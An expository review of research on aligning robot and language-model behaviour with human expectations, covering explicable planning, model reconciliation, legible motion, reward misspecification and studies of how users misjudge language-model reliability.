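A planning program works from a model of the task, which lists the actions the robot can take, what each one requires, what it changes, and how much time, energy or other resources it uses. The program looks for the plan, or sequence of actions, that reaches the goal with the fewest resources. Somebody watching the robot has a mental model of the same things, but it may be wrong. They may not know, for example, that rubble has blocked a corridor or that the robot can turn sharply without falling over.

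The theory assumes that this person expects the plan that would be optimal if their own model were correct. When the two models differ, the robot's optimal plan can look wasteful or dangerous. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, precisely calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car with fast sensors and steering, but a passenger who assumes it has human driving ability may think it reckless.

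A robot can either conform to what people expect or change their expectations by explaining itself, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe in a book-length overview of the field. Conforming is called explicable planning. An explicable plan is close to the expected one, and Kulkarni and colleagues define it as the plan that minimises

cost of the plan + distance from the expected plan.

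The robot can't always copy the expected plan, because that plan may be impossible or extremely inefficient. For example, a person with an old map may expect the robot to go down a corridor that is now blocked.

Explaining a robot's plan by correcting a person's model is called model reconciliation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a robot that keeps its optimal plan and gives the person enough information to make that plan optimal in their model too. The robot doesn't have to correct all of the person's mistakes. If ten corridors are blocked but only two of them affect the route, it can mention just those two.

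### Conforming, explaining or saying nothing

Suppose the robot's most efficient plan has a penalty of 6 and is 4 units away from the plan the person expects, which has a penalty of 9. Explaining the efficient plan adds 2 to the penalty and reduces the distance to zero, because the person then expects that plan. Each unit of distance adds w to the penalty, where w might be close to zero in an empty warehouse and high beside a nervous passenger.

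| | Total cost | If w = 0.25 | If w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan, no explanation | 6 + 4w | 7 | 10 |
| Cheapest plan, with explanation | 6 + 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Expected plan | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot should act without comment when w is below 0.5, because 6 + 4w is then less than 8. Above 0.5, it should explain. It should follow the expected plan only if explaining costs more than 3 and w is above 0.75, because both other options then cost more than 9. A robot searching a collapsed building over a poor radio link might be in this position, since every message would add a lot to the cost.

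Explaining becomes more worthwhile when the robot does the same task repeatedly for the same person, because one explanation may last for months, while the expected plan costs 3 extra every time. Even if explaining cost 10, ten tasks would cost 70 with a single explanation and 90 with the expected plan. A robotaxi gets little of this benefit with pedestrians, because it would have to explain itself to each new one.

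A robot can also mix the two approaches. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot with new abilities after a software update could reveal a few of them at a time and otherwise work as it did before. A robot can also explain partly through its actions. In an example from *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019), a robot takes a route that involves opening a door. The observer sees the door open, so the robot only has to explain that a corridor elsewhere is blocked.

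### Raters' views of explicable plans

Before testing explicable planning, Kulkarni and colleagues studied what 20 licensed drivers expected of a self-driving car. The drivers watched simulations of the car and marked each of its actions as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that the drivers found explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers used the majority answers to build a model of what a person expects. All 20 drivers said that the car should signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions because the drivers were so divided on them.

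A program then learned to predict the scores from three measures of how far a plan was from the expected one. The measures compared which actions the plans contained, how one action made the next possible, and the car's situation at each step. Using several measures matters because each misses some differences. For example, a car that changes lanes and then signals takes the same actions as one that signals first, so the two plans are identical on the first measure.

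Ten people rated the plans for 13 new driving problems, and in every problem the explicable plan had a higher average score than the plan chosen only for efficiency. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven of the problems and equally efficient in the other six. A robot can therefore sometimes behave as people expect without losing efficiency, as when a car only has to signal at the right moment, but nothing in an ordinary planner makes it choose the explicable plan over others that are equally efficient.

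The researchers also tested a delivery robot carrying drinks and electronic devices. The most efficient plan put both on one tray, while the explicable plan took them separately. Nine people rated plans for eight problems and scored the explicable ones higher, but those plans were always less efficient because the robot had to make extra trips.

The groups were small, and the raters judged actions they had just watched instead of predicting what the robot would do. Some of them were probably judging what the robot should do rather than what they expected it to do. The questionnaire asked what a car "should" do, and people may object to a cup of coffee beside a laptop even if they know that the robot will carry them together. The cup could spill, so the people's model may have been better than the robot's, and a robot that treats every difference as the person's mistake would miss that.

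Conforming to people's expectations also leaves their mistakes uncorrected. If a car always changes lanes gently because its passengers expect it to, they never learn that it can swerve, and they may be badly surprised when it has to. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that methods that make a robot understandable can also be used to deceive people, because a program that models a person's false beliefs can exploit them.

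### Explaining a route to a rescue commander

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the other approach in a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot inside a damaged building knew which paths were open, but its human commander outside had a map from before the disaster.

In the first study, 22 people took the robot's part and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 of the participants to show that each route was valid and the best available, and most of their explanations marked every difference between the two maps. They gave the other ten the same instructions but also asked them to use as little information as possible. These ten mostly marked the smallest set of changes that made the route the best one, which is what the algorithm computes. People can therefore produce this kind of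 explanation naturally, at least when they have a reason to be brief.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander on 12 maps. They had to say whether the robot's route was the best possible or merely workable, and could ask for an explanation first. Those who asked usually gave the right answer. They could see the route they were judging, unlike participants in experiments on whether explanations help people predict what an AI system will do.

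About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the game's scoring, and a calculation supports them. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and an explanation cost 5. Someone with a chance p of being right could expect

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

points from answering immediately. An explanation that settled the question would leave 45. Asking was therefore worthwhile for anyone less than about 93% sure. Participants also knew that their maps might be out of date, so a route that matched their expectations was not necessarily reassuring.

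Their requests also expose a weakness in the theory, which treats the expected plan as the optimal one in the person's model. People find it hard to work out the optimal route across a map, and may have only a vague idea of what to expect. Some people asked for an explanation of almost every unexpected route and others seldom did, so a robot would need to learn a different w for each person.

Conforming was expensive in these tests, as the averages show.

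| | Average plan cost | Average number of map changes to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Plan the person expected | 16 | 0 |

The 2017 algorithm chooses between such plans by minimizing the length of the explanation plus α times the extra plan cost, where α sets the weight of the extra cost. With these averages, the totals are 2.5 for the lowest-cost plan, 1 + 3α for the compromise and 10.5α for the expected plan. The expected plan is best when α is below about 0.13, the compromise when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the lowest-cost plan when α is above 0.5. These ranges are only a rough illustration because the three averages come from different sets of maps.

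### Motion that reveals its goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that the best way for a robot to move depends on whether the person watching knows its goal. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

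Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to show how being predictable differs from being easy to read. People expect a friend's diary to be in the friend's usual scrawl, even though it is hard to read. Careful lettering would be easier to read but more surprising.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 5 units from each of two objects that are 6 units apart, and is going to pick up the one on the right. The shortest path is a straight line to that object. In a simple version of the researchers' model, the observer works out how much closer the hand has come to each object and subtracts the left object's figure from the right's. The odds that the hand is reaching for the right object are then e raised to that difference. The table shows what this observer would conclude after the hand has moved 1 unit.

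| | Straight towards the object | Sideways to the right first |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the right-hand object | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Progress towards the left-hand object | 0.18 | −0.66 |
| Probability given to the right-hand object | 69% | 77% |
| Length of the whole path | 5.00 | 5.47 |

The sideways path is about 9% longer, but it reveals the goal sooner because no efficient path to the left-hand object would begin that way. Anyone who already knew the goal would find the path odd.

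The researchers tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants knew the goal and rated how well the motion matched their expectations on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the direct motion 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated motion. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the exaggerated motion averaged 6.75 and the direct motion 5.73. Both effects were small, and the type of motion accounted for about 2% of the variation in each case.

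HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct motion more predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its hand would go around the other object to avoid knocking it over, while another thought it would push against that object for support. Designers need to know what people expect before they can make a planner match it, and these five people had no shared expectation.

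A robot can also exaggerate its motion too much. In the example, the observer's confidence keeps rising as the hand moves further to the right, even after it passes the object, but real observers would start to wonder whether something was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the motion could depart from what people expected. They tested seven versions of the dot's motion, with usable answers from 297 people. Moderate exaggeration helped people identify the goal, but further exaggeration did not help more. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the motion, confidence was highest for the moderate version. With the most exaggerated version, people were more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

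Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made collaboration more fluent when people worked beside a physical robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies that link legible motion to greater comfort, trust and perceived safety. A car that slows and moves over early before a turn may be better for a waiting cyclist than one that takes the smoothest line.

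### When no reward function works

Designers often specify what they want through a reward function, which scores what a system does. The system then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats the reward as a person's attempt to bring about behaviour they already have in mind. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on what the person believes about the robot.

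In this framework, each expectation sets a limit on how often the robot should visit certain states, or situations it can be in. "Never enter the stairwell" means the frequency for the stairwell is zero, and "reach the kitchen" means the frequency for the kitchen is above zero. People don't have to think in numbers, because the notation only has to describe what they want.

A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every policy the person thinks the robot might choose would meet all their expectations, assuming the person's model is correct. It is "misspecified" if it is human-sufficient but at least one of the best policies in the robot's model breaks an expectation. A policy is "expectation-aligned" if it meets all the person's expectations when evaluated in the robot's model.

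Their main example is a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot can do nothing more in either. A supervisor wants the robot to end up in the safe state, but she is wrong about which switch leads to which state.

| | Supervisor's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Switch A | Safe | Unsafe |
| Switch B | Unsafe | Safe |

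Suppose pressing A earns a points and pressing B earns b points. The supervisor thinks A is the safe switch, so she wants a to be greater than b. The robot then presses A and ends up in the unsafe state. If b is greater than a, the robot presses B and reaches the safe state, but she would reject that reward because she thinks pressing B leads to disaster. Equal rewards leave the robot free to press either switch, so they do not guarantee safety.

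This example proves the theorem that a person and a robot can have models for which no reward function is both acceptable to the person and right for the robot. The robot in the example can do what the supervisor wants, and she has made no mistake in turning her beliefs into a reward. Some earlier methods treat a stated reward as a clue to the person's true reward function and try to recover that function, but here no reward function works in both models.

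The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The example also depends on attaching the rewards to the presses. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, a single reward would both satisfy her and send the robot to switch B. Specifying the result instead of the method is therefore one way to avoid the problem in this example.

Another option is to correct the supervisor's model. Once someone tells her what the switches do, she will accept a reward for pressing B. This is model reconciliation again, and it requires the effort of explaining.

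### Inferring the expectation behind the reward

The robot can also leave the supervisor's model as it is and infer what she was trying to achieve. Her expectation that the robot will end up safe makes sense in both models, but her reward for pressing switch A makes sense only in hers. If the robot knows that she thinks A is the safe switch, it can work out that she rewarded pressing it because she wanted the robot to be safe. It can then press B to get the result she wanted.

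She might still be alarmed to see the robot do this, because she would have predicted that it would press A and she thinks B is dangerous. Its action would surprise her even though the result is what she expects. A short explanation before it acts would still be worthwhile.

Mechergui and Sreedharan turn this inference into an algorithm. The robot starts with the person's model and the reward they gave. If none of the best policies in that model visits a state, the person may want the robot to avoid it, and if all of them do, the person may want the robot to go there. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that satisfies all these possible wishes. When it can't find one, it asks about the conflicting states, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this?", and tries again with the answers.

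They tested the algorithm on five kinds of navigation task, in which the person's model was wrong about things such as obstacles, doors or puddles. The algorithm asked an average of 1.4 to about 14 questions, with the most on an 11-by-11 grid, and took less than five minutes even on the largest grids. An adapted version of inverse reward design, one of the methods that look for a single true reward, asked no questions and usually broke at least one expectation. Another method, which does ask questions, solved none of the tasks within 30 minutes.

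No people took part in these tests. A program supplied correct answers, and the robot knew exactly what the imaginary person believed. Under those conditions the algorithm is guaranteed never to choose a policy that breaks an expectation, but the guarantee would not hold if the robot misjudged a person's beliefs. The example of HERB's observers suggests that a robot could easily make that mistake.

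*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by letting the robot work with a set of models the person might have. The paper studies wishes that people leave unstated because they think the robot will fulfil them anyway. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a famous art museum and assumes that it will cross the river and pass through the city centre. She doesn't know about the metro, which would take her there underground. She may have been looking forward to the walk, but she didn't think to ask for it.

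The algorithm finds the states that the person would consider unavoidable on the way to the goal, such as crossing the river, and treats each one as something the person might want. If one route can include all of them, the robot takes it without asking. Otherwise it chooses questions that keep the expected burden of asking as low as possible. The tourist can probably say whether she wants to see the river, even if she can't list everything she is taking for granted.

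The method looks only for wishes of this kind. The tourist might also dislike stairs and have forgotten to mention it. If she imagined that a route without stairs was possible, the algorithm will not ask about them, because it asks only about things she considers unavoidable.

### When being predictable costs less

In the worked example, the expected plan had a cost 3 higher than the robot's lowest-cost plan. This comparison assumes that the robot's costs don't depend on how others respond. On a road, they do depend on this, because a driver who can tell what a self-driving car will do can keep out of its way.

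Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested this in simulations published in 2025. Each robot used a prediction model to forecast what the others would do, and also to estimate what they would forecast about it. It then chose a path by minimising

task cost + λ × difference between its plan and the forecast,

where λ is the weight given to being predictable. The difference is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the plan and the forecast are bell curves with the same spread σ and their centres are a distance d apart, it equals d²/2σ². With a spread of 1 metre, a path 2 metres from the forecast has a penalty of 2λ and one 4 metres away has a penalty of 8λ. Small departures are therefore cheap and large ones expensive, and any departure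 costs less when the forecast is vague.

In one test, four robots at the corners of a square each had to swap places with the robot opposite. To do so, they all had to pass on the left or all pass on the right. Without a penalty for unpredictability, they kept revising their plans. Adding the penalty reduced the size of these revisions by about three-quarters, and the robots accelerated much less. The forecast acted like a social convention, slightly favouring one side when both were equally good.

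The effect was larger on simulated roads. Without the penalty, 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs at a lane merge ended in deadlock, because each car forecast that the other might go and hesitated. The penalty eliminated the deadlocks and the cars travelled further, but they revised their plans more, partly because the forecasts did not follow the shape of the road exactly.

The researchers also placed one simulated car among recordings of human drivers. Only that car used the penalty.

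| Scene | Collisions: no penalty | Moderate | Heavy | Distance: no penalty | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75 m | 68 m | 56 m |
| Second crossing | 87% | 0% | 23% | 76 m | 55 m | 38 m |
| Intersection | 27% | 0% | 0% | 70 m | 73 m | 72 m |
| Emergency | 53% | 0% | 0% | 61 m | 69 m | 60 m |

With a moderate penalty, the car avoided every collision, and in two of the scenes it also travelled further. In those two scenes, predictability and performance improved together, much as Waymo's David Margines said they did when its cars became more assertive. But the car made less progress at the crossings, and some collisions returned in one scene when the penalty was heavy.

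The recorded drivers could not react, so they cannot have made way for a more predictable car. The researchers think the car did better because it drove more like the people in the prediction model's training data, which kept the model's forecasts of the other cars accurate. The tests with several robots assumed that they all shared one prediction model. A warehouse operator could give all its robots the same model, but competing car makers would have to agree on one, and pedestrians don't use one.

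Giving too much weight to predictability can also stop a robot from doing its job. In another of Chiva Gil and colleagues' simulations, a robot was heading for one of two goals while an observer was 70% confident that it was heading for the other. With a heavy penalty for unpredictability, the robot moved towards the goal the observer expected, which strengthened the observer's mistaken belief. The penalty for turning back therefore grew with each step, and the robot never reached its own goal.

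## What people expect of language models, and what the models do

The planning methods for robots require someone to write down a goal and a list of possible actions. Nobody can do that for a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text. The same model can summarise a contract, debug software or plan a holiday, and its developers cannot list everything people will ask of it. Unlike a driverless car, it therefore has no stated operational design domain, and users mostly find out what it is good for by trying it.

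Mismatches between what people expect and what a system does are harder to count for language models than for cars. People agree on what a car should do at a stopped school bus, but for a language model researchers have to decide which requests to include and whose expectations to compare with the answers. Different choices can give very different results.

### Why a better model can be worse in use

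Most tests give every model the same questions, but in real use people choose what to ask based on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these beliefs. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to do elementary arithmetic but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for how people go from seeing one answer to forming expectations about others.

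They use an example from mathematics to explain why this matters. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
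| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| What the user concludes | It can do only arithmetic | It can do all mathematics |
| Questions the user gives it | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers received | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers received | 0 | 100 |

Model B is at least as good as Model A in every subject, yet a third of the answers its user receives are wrong. Its user also receives 100 more right answers than Model A's user, so which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the models are equally useful. If it does more harm, Model A is more useful. A user who knew about the gap in Model B's abilities would skip single-variable calculus and get 200 right answers and no wrong ones, so the problem is that the user's expectations aren't detailed enough.

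Vafa and colleagues proved that such a reversal is possible for any two models if one gets right everything the other does and neither is always right or always wrong. These reversals could still be rare, as with the robot and the two switches.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change what people expected of the second, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs where it would, and used more of those. The program's predictions suggest that people revise their expectations more readily after a wrong answer than after a right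 one.

The researchers used the trained program to estimate what people would expect of eight models, and compared the estimates with the models' actual answers. A model scores higher when expectations are high on questions it gets right and low on questions it gets wrong. For a user willing to rely on any model that seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, which amounts to giving a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored best, at 0.392.

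That last difference is tiny. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The estimates imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, so they would be badly overconfident in either model. The ranking is based on simulated expectations and 500 sampled pairs of questions, and no participant chose a model for a real task. The study is stronger evidence that people generalise consistently than that better models mislead them more.

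Llama-2, another of the eight models, worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one. In each case, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

### Easy questions and confident answers

All eight of those models are now old, as are the 32 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), which were released between 2020 and 2023. That study compared its models' answers with how hard people expected each question to be, in areas such as addition, anagrams and geography.

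On average, the models made more mistakes on questions that people thought were harder, but no question seemed so easy to people that they could safely skip checking the answer. A model that could add numbers with dozens of digits might fail when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user wrote the sum with a plus sign. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

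The way models failed also changed. Early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, which users could see at once, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' work, people reliably caught errors only in easy additions and in a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are simple to verify.

A model could help by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with 301 people and three models of that period. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which users do not normally see. They calculated this confidence from the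 probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how accurate the models were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would be more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling the answers apart.

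Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and had better resolution. But the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so a warning that an answer was doubtful did not help them find the right one. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up.

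Wording that matches a model's confidence helps users spot errors only to the extent that the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed studies of factual questions and found that models were typically more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. The paper estimates that a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce the rate to 5%. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer fewer than 400, giving at most about 375 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Declining the other 600 or more would frustrate most users, so developers have a reason to accept more errors.

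Words for probability can also mislead people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a side effect with a 25% chance, and a patient takes it to mean 10%. The patient is falsely reassured even though the model's estimate was sound.

Models' ratings of a problem's difficulty predict whether they will solve it less well than their confidence in a particular answer predicts whether it is correct. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and separately rated each problem's difficulty without solving it. They could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring to a problem reduced the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on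 problems the models had rated easy. A user who checked only the problems a model rated hard would miss many of these errors.

### Feeling able to predict a system

People may not know how well they can predict a system. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, so that researchers can compare that feeling with people's actual predictions. People rate six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether users have seen enough of the system's behaviour, whether that behaviour is consistent, and whether they feel able to predict it overall.

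The problems of seeing too little of a system's behavior and seeing inconsistent behavior have different remedies. More experience helps a user who has seen only a few examples, but it doesn't help anyone predict a random outcome, such as the next roll of a die. Users of language models face both problems to some degree. Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers.

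In the first of two studies, 200 people saw examples from an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The program's five versions varied in how many examples people saw and how consistently it behaved. The questionnaire distinguished the versions that differed most, but not those that differed only slightly.

The second study, also of 200 people, used a working program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. The program was error-prone and classed "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted what it would do with new reviews. Some also saw which words had mattered most, either as a heatmap that shaded the words or as a bar chart.

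Participants who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than those who saw bar charts of the same information, but their predictions were no more accurate. The clear difference was between the two formats, so the study does not establish that either one makes a system feel more predictable than no explanation does. It does show that a designer can change how predictable a system feels without making people better at predicting it.

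For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. These participants predicted the program much less accurately, yet they did not rate it as less predictable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people judged the mood of each review for themselves and assumed the program would agree, which they could not do with the invented shapes. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study may have missed a small drop in their ratings, but their accuracy fell enough that they should have noticed something.

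Across the second study, the correlation between how predictable the program felt and how accurately people predicted it was only 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including trust, people who felt better able to predict the program made moderately better predictions. People who trusted the program more predicted it less accurately.

These were simple classifiers, so the results may not carry over to language models. But the suggested mistake seems easy to make with language models too, because a user who finds a question easy may assume that it is also easy for the model. Some people also do not want complete predictability. In interviews for the questionnaire, one person said that AI had to be "just unpredictable enough" and gave a computer opponent in a racing game as an example.

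### What users ask for next

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, measured users' normative expectations. Users rarely state all of these at the start, but often reveal them when they reply. Someone who asks for a cover letter and then replies "shorter, and don't mention the gap in my career" has revealed two expectations that the first letter should have met.

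To build a test called ExpectBench, the researchers started with 4.8 million real conversations and extracted 34,876 such expectations from follow-up messages in 12,000 of them, about three per conversation. Each new model answers the user's request, and GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, scores from 1 to 5 how well the answer meets each expectation.

GPT-4o, which was the judge, also had the highest average score of the six models tested, 2.72. The other five averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. Using GPT-4o as the judge could have raised its own score, but the scores it gave agreed closely with those of four human annotators on a sample of 283 expectations. The models were better at writing coherently than at being practical or complying with the user's constraints.

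Li and colleagues also asked the models to predict the expectations from the opening request alone. Given ten guesses to cover about three expectations, the best model anticipated only around 40%. Some of the rest may be impossible to guess, since a request for a cover letter, for example, doesn't reveal a gap in the person's career. A human assistant would probably miss many of them too without asking questions.

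ExpectBench leaves out people who were satisfied with the first answer and never wrote back, so low scores on it do not mean that models usually disappoint their users. Suppose an older model satisfies 80 out of 100 users, and researchers build a test from the complaints of the other 20. A newer model that would satisfy 90 of the original 100 users, including 10 of those 20, would score only 50% on the test.

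A follow-up can also express a new wish. Someone who reads a recipe and then asks for a vegetarian version may have only just remembered that a guest doesn't eat meat. Counting that request as an unmet expectation of the first answer makes the model look worse than it was.

GPT-4o is more than two years old, and the other five models were small, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The scores are therefore poor evidence about the leading models of late 2026, although the test could be run on them.

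To close the gap, the researchers added a small component that infers what a user probably wants and passes this to the main model. This raised the average score of one small model from 2.17 to 2.37 and of another from 2.39 to 2.50. These gains are modest, and asking the user a question first, as some planning robots do, might achieve more.

### Questions that people find easy

The best evidence on current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which measures how consistently 18 models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs are in a picture. AI models sometimes miscount the mugs, even though they can now produce computer-checked proofs of famous mathematical conjectures.

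It contains 544 questions in 136 sets of four. Each set has an original question and three close variants that change details such as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers kept an original question only if at least three of the four people who tried it without tools succeeded. They also required that a failure by a leading model would seem absurd.

Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would be right on one try, four times in a row on the same question, and four times in a row on all four questions in a set, which requires 16 correct answers. The final column below shows what the result would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

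| Model | One try | Four tries, same question | All 16 answers in a set | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

A small difference between models on one try can become a large one when a user needs consistent results. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the third. Refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

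Each model's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions, so it did better than it would have if its errors had been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. With four tries instead of one, its chance of at least one right answer rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so asking again would seldom help a user. For Claude Opus 5.5, the chance rose from 91.2% to 94.2%. Asking a question several times and comparing the answers would therefore be a more useful check for some models than for others.

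The variants also test the kind of generalization that Vafa and colleagues studied. Somebody who sees a model answer three versions of a question correctly will expect it to answer the fourth. But when one of the 12 best models got anything wrong in a set, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three for 11 in total. A user could not have discovered the problem by trying the easier versions or by switching to most of the other models.

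People's sense of difficulty did not help predict which types of question would cause the models trouble. Before the weaker questions were removed, people were right on 76% of the mathematical and symbolic questions and 84% of those about pictures. The models did better on mathematical questions (98% in the final test) than on pictures (83%). The two sets of questions differed, so only the order is comparable. Still, a person who checked a model's logic carefully and trusted its counting would be checking the wrong things. The earlier finding that harder sums cause more errors than easier ones is consistent with this, because it compared questions within one type of task.

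Letting a model compute more before it answers can fix part of the problem. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its success on full sets of mathematical questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its success on sets about pictures rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Newer models also do better. By the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra failed on 16.6% of sets and GPT-6.2 Astra on 7.6%.

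The researchers deliberately targeted weak spots by keeping only questions that had caused at least one failure in a group of earlier models, so these percentages do not apply to everyday use. The results also do not show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on one try. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly or on the variants, but a person who made independent errors at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

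Other tests have also found that models perform inconsistently. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 followed word-count instructions 96% of the time, but only 88% when it had to succeed consistently on slightly different versions of them. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task and found that several had one flawless run, which alone would have ranked them among the best, and another in which they failed completely.

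### What each measure leaves out

| Study | Whose expectations it uses | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | People who have seen one earlier answer | Expected success and actual success | Real decisions about when to use a model |
| Steyvers and colleagues | People reading a finished answer | Confidence in the answer and its correctness | How people choose what to ask |
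| Schuff and colleagues | People who have seen examples of a program's decisions | Felt predictability and accurate prediction | Systems as varied as language models |
| Li and colleagues | Users who wrote back | New answers and what those users wanted | Satisfied users, and what users predicted |
| Kelly and colleagues | The test's designers | Answers to repeated and slightly altered questions | What users expect or normally ask |

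A model can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a bookkeeper gives a model 100 photographed receipts and asks for the totals. It reads 97 correctly and gets the same three wrong every time. The model is highly consistent, and the bookkeeper may correctly expect about three errors. But she may not know which receipts to check, and she may be annoyed because she wanted the totals in a spreadsheet.

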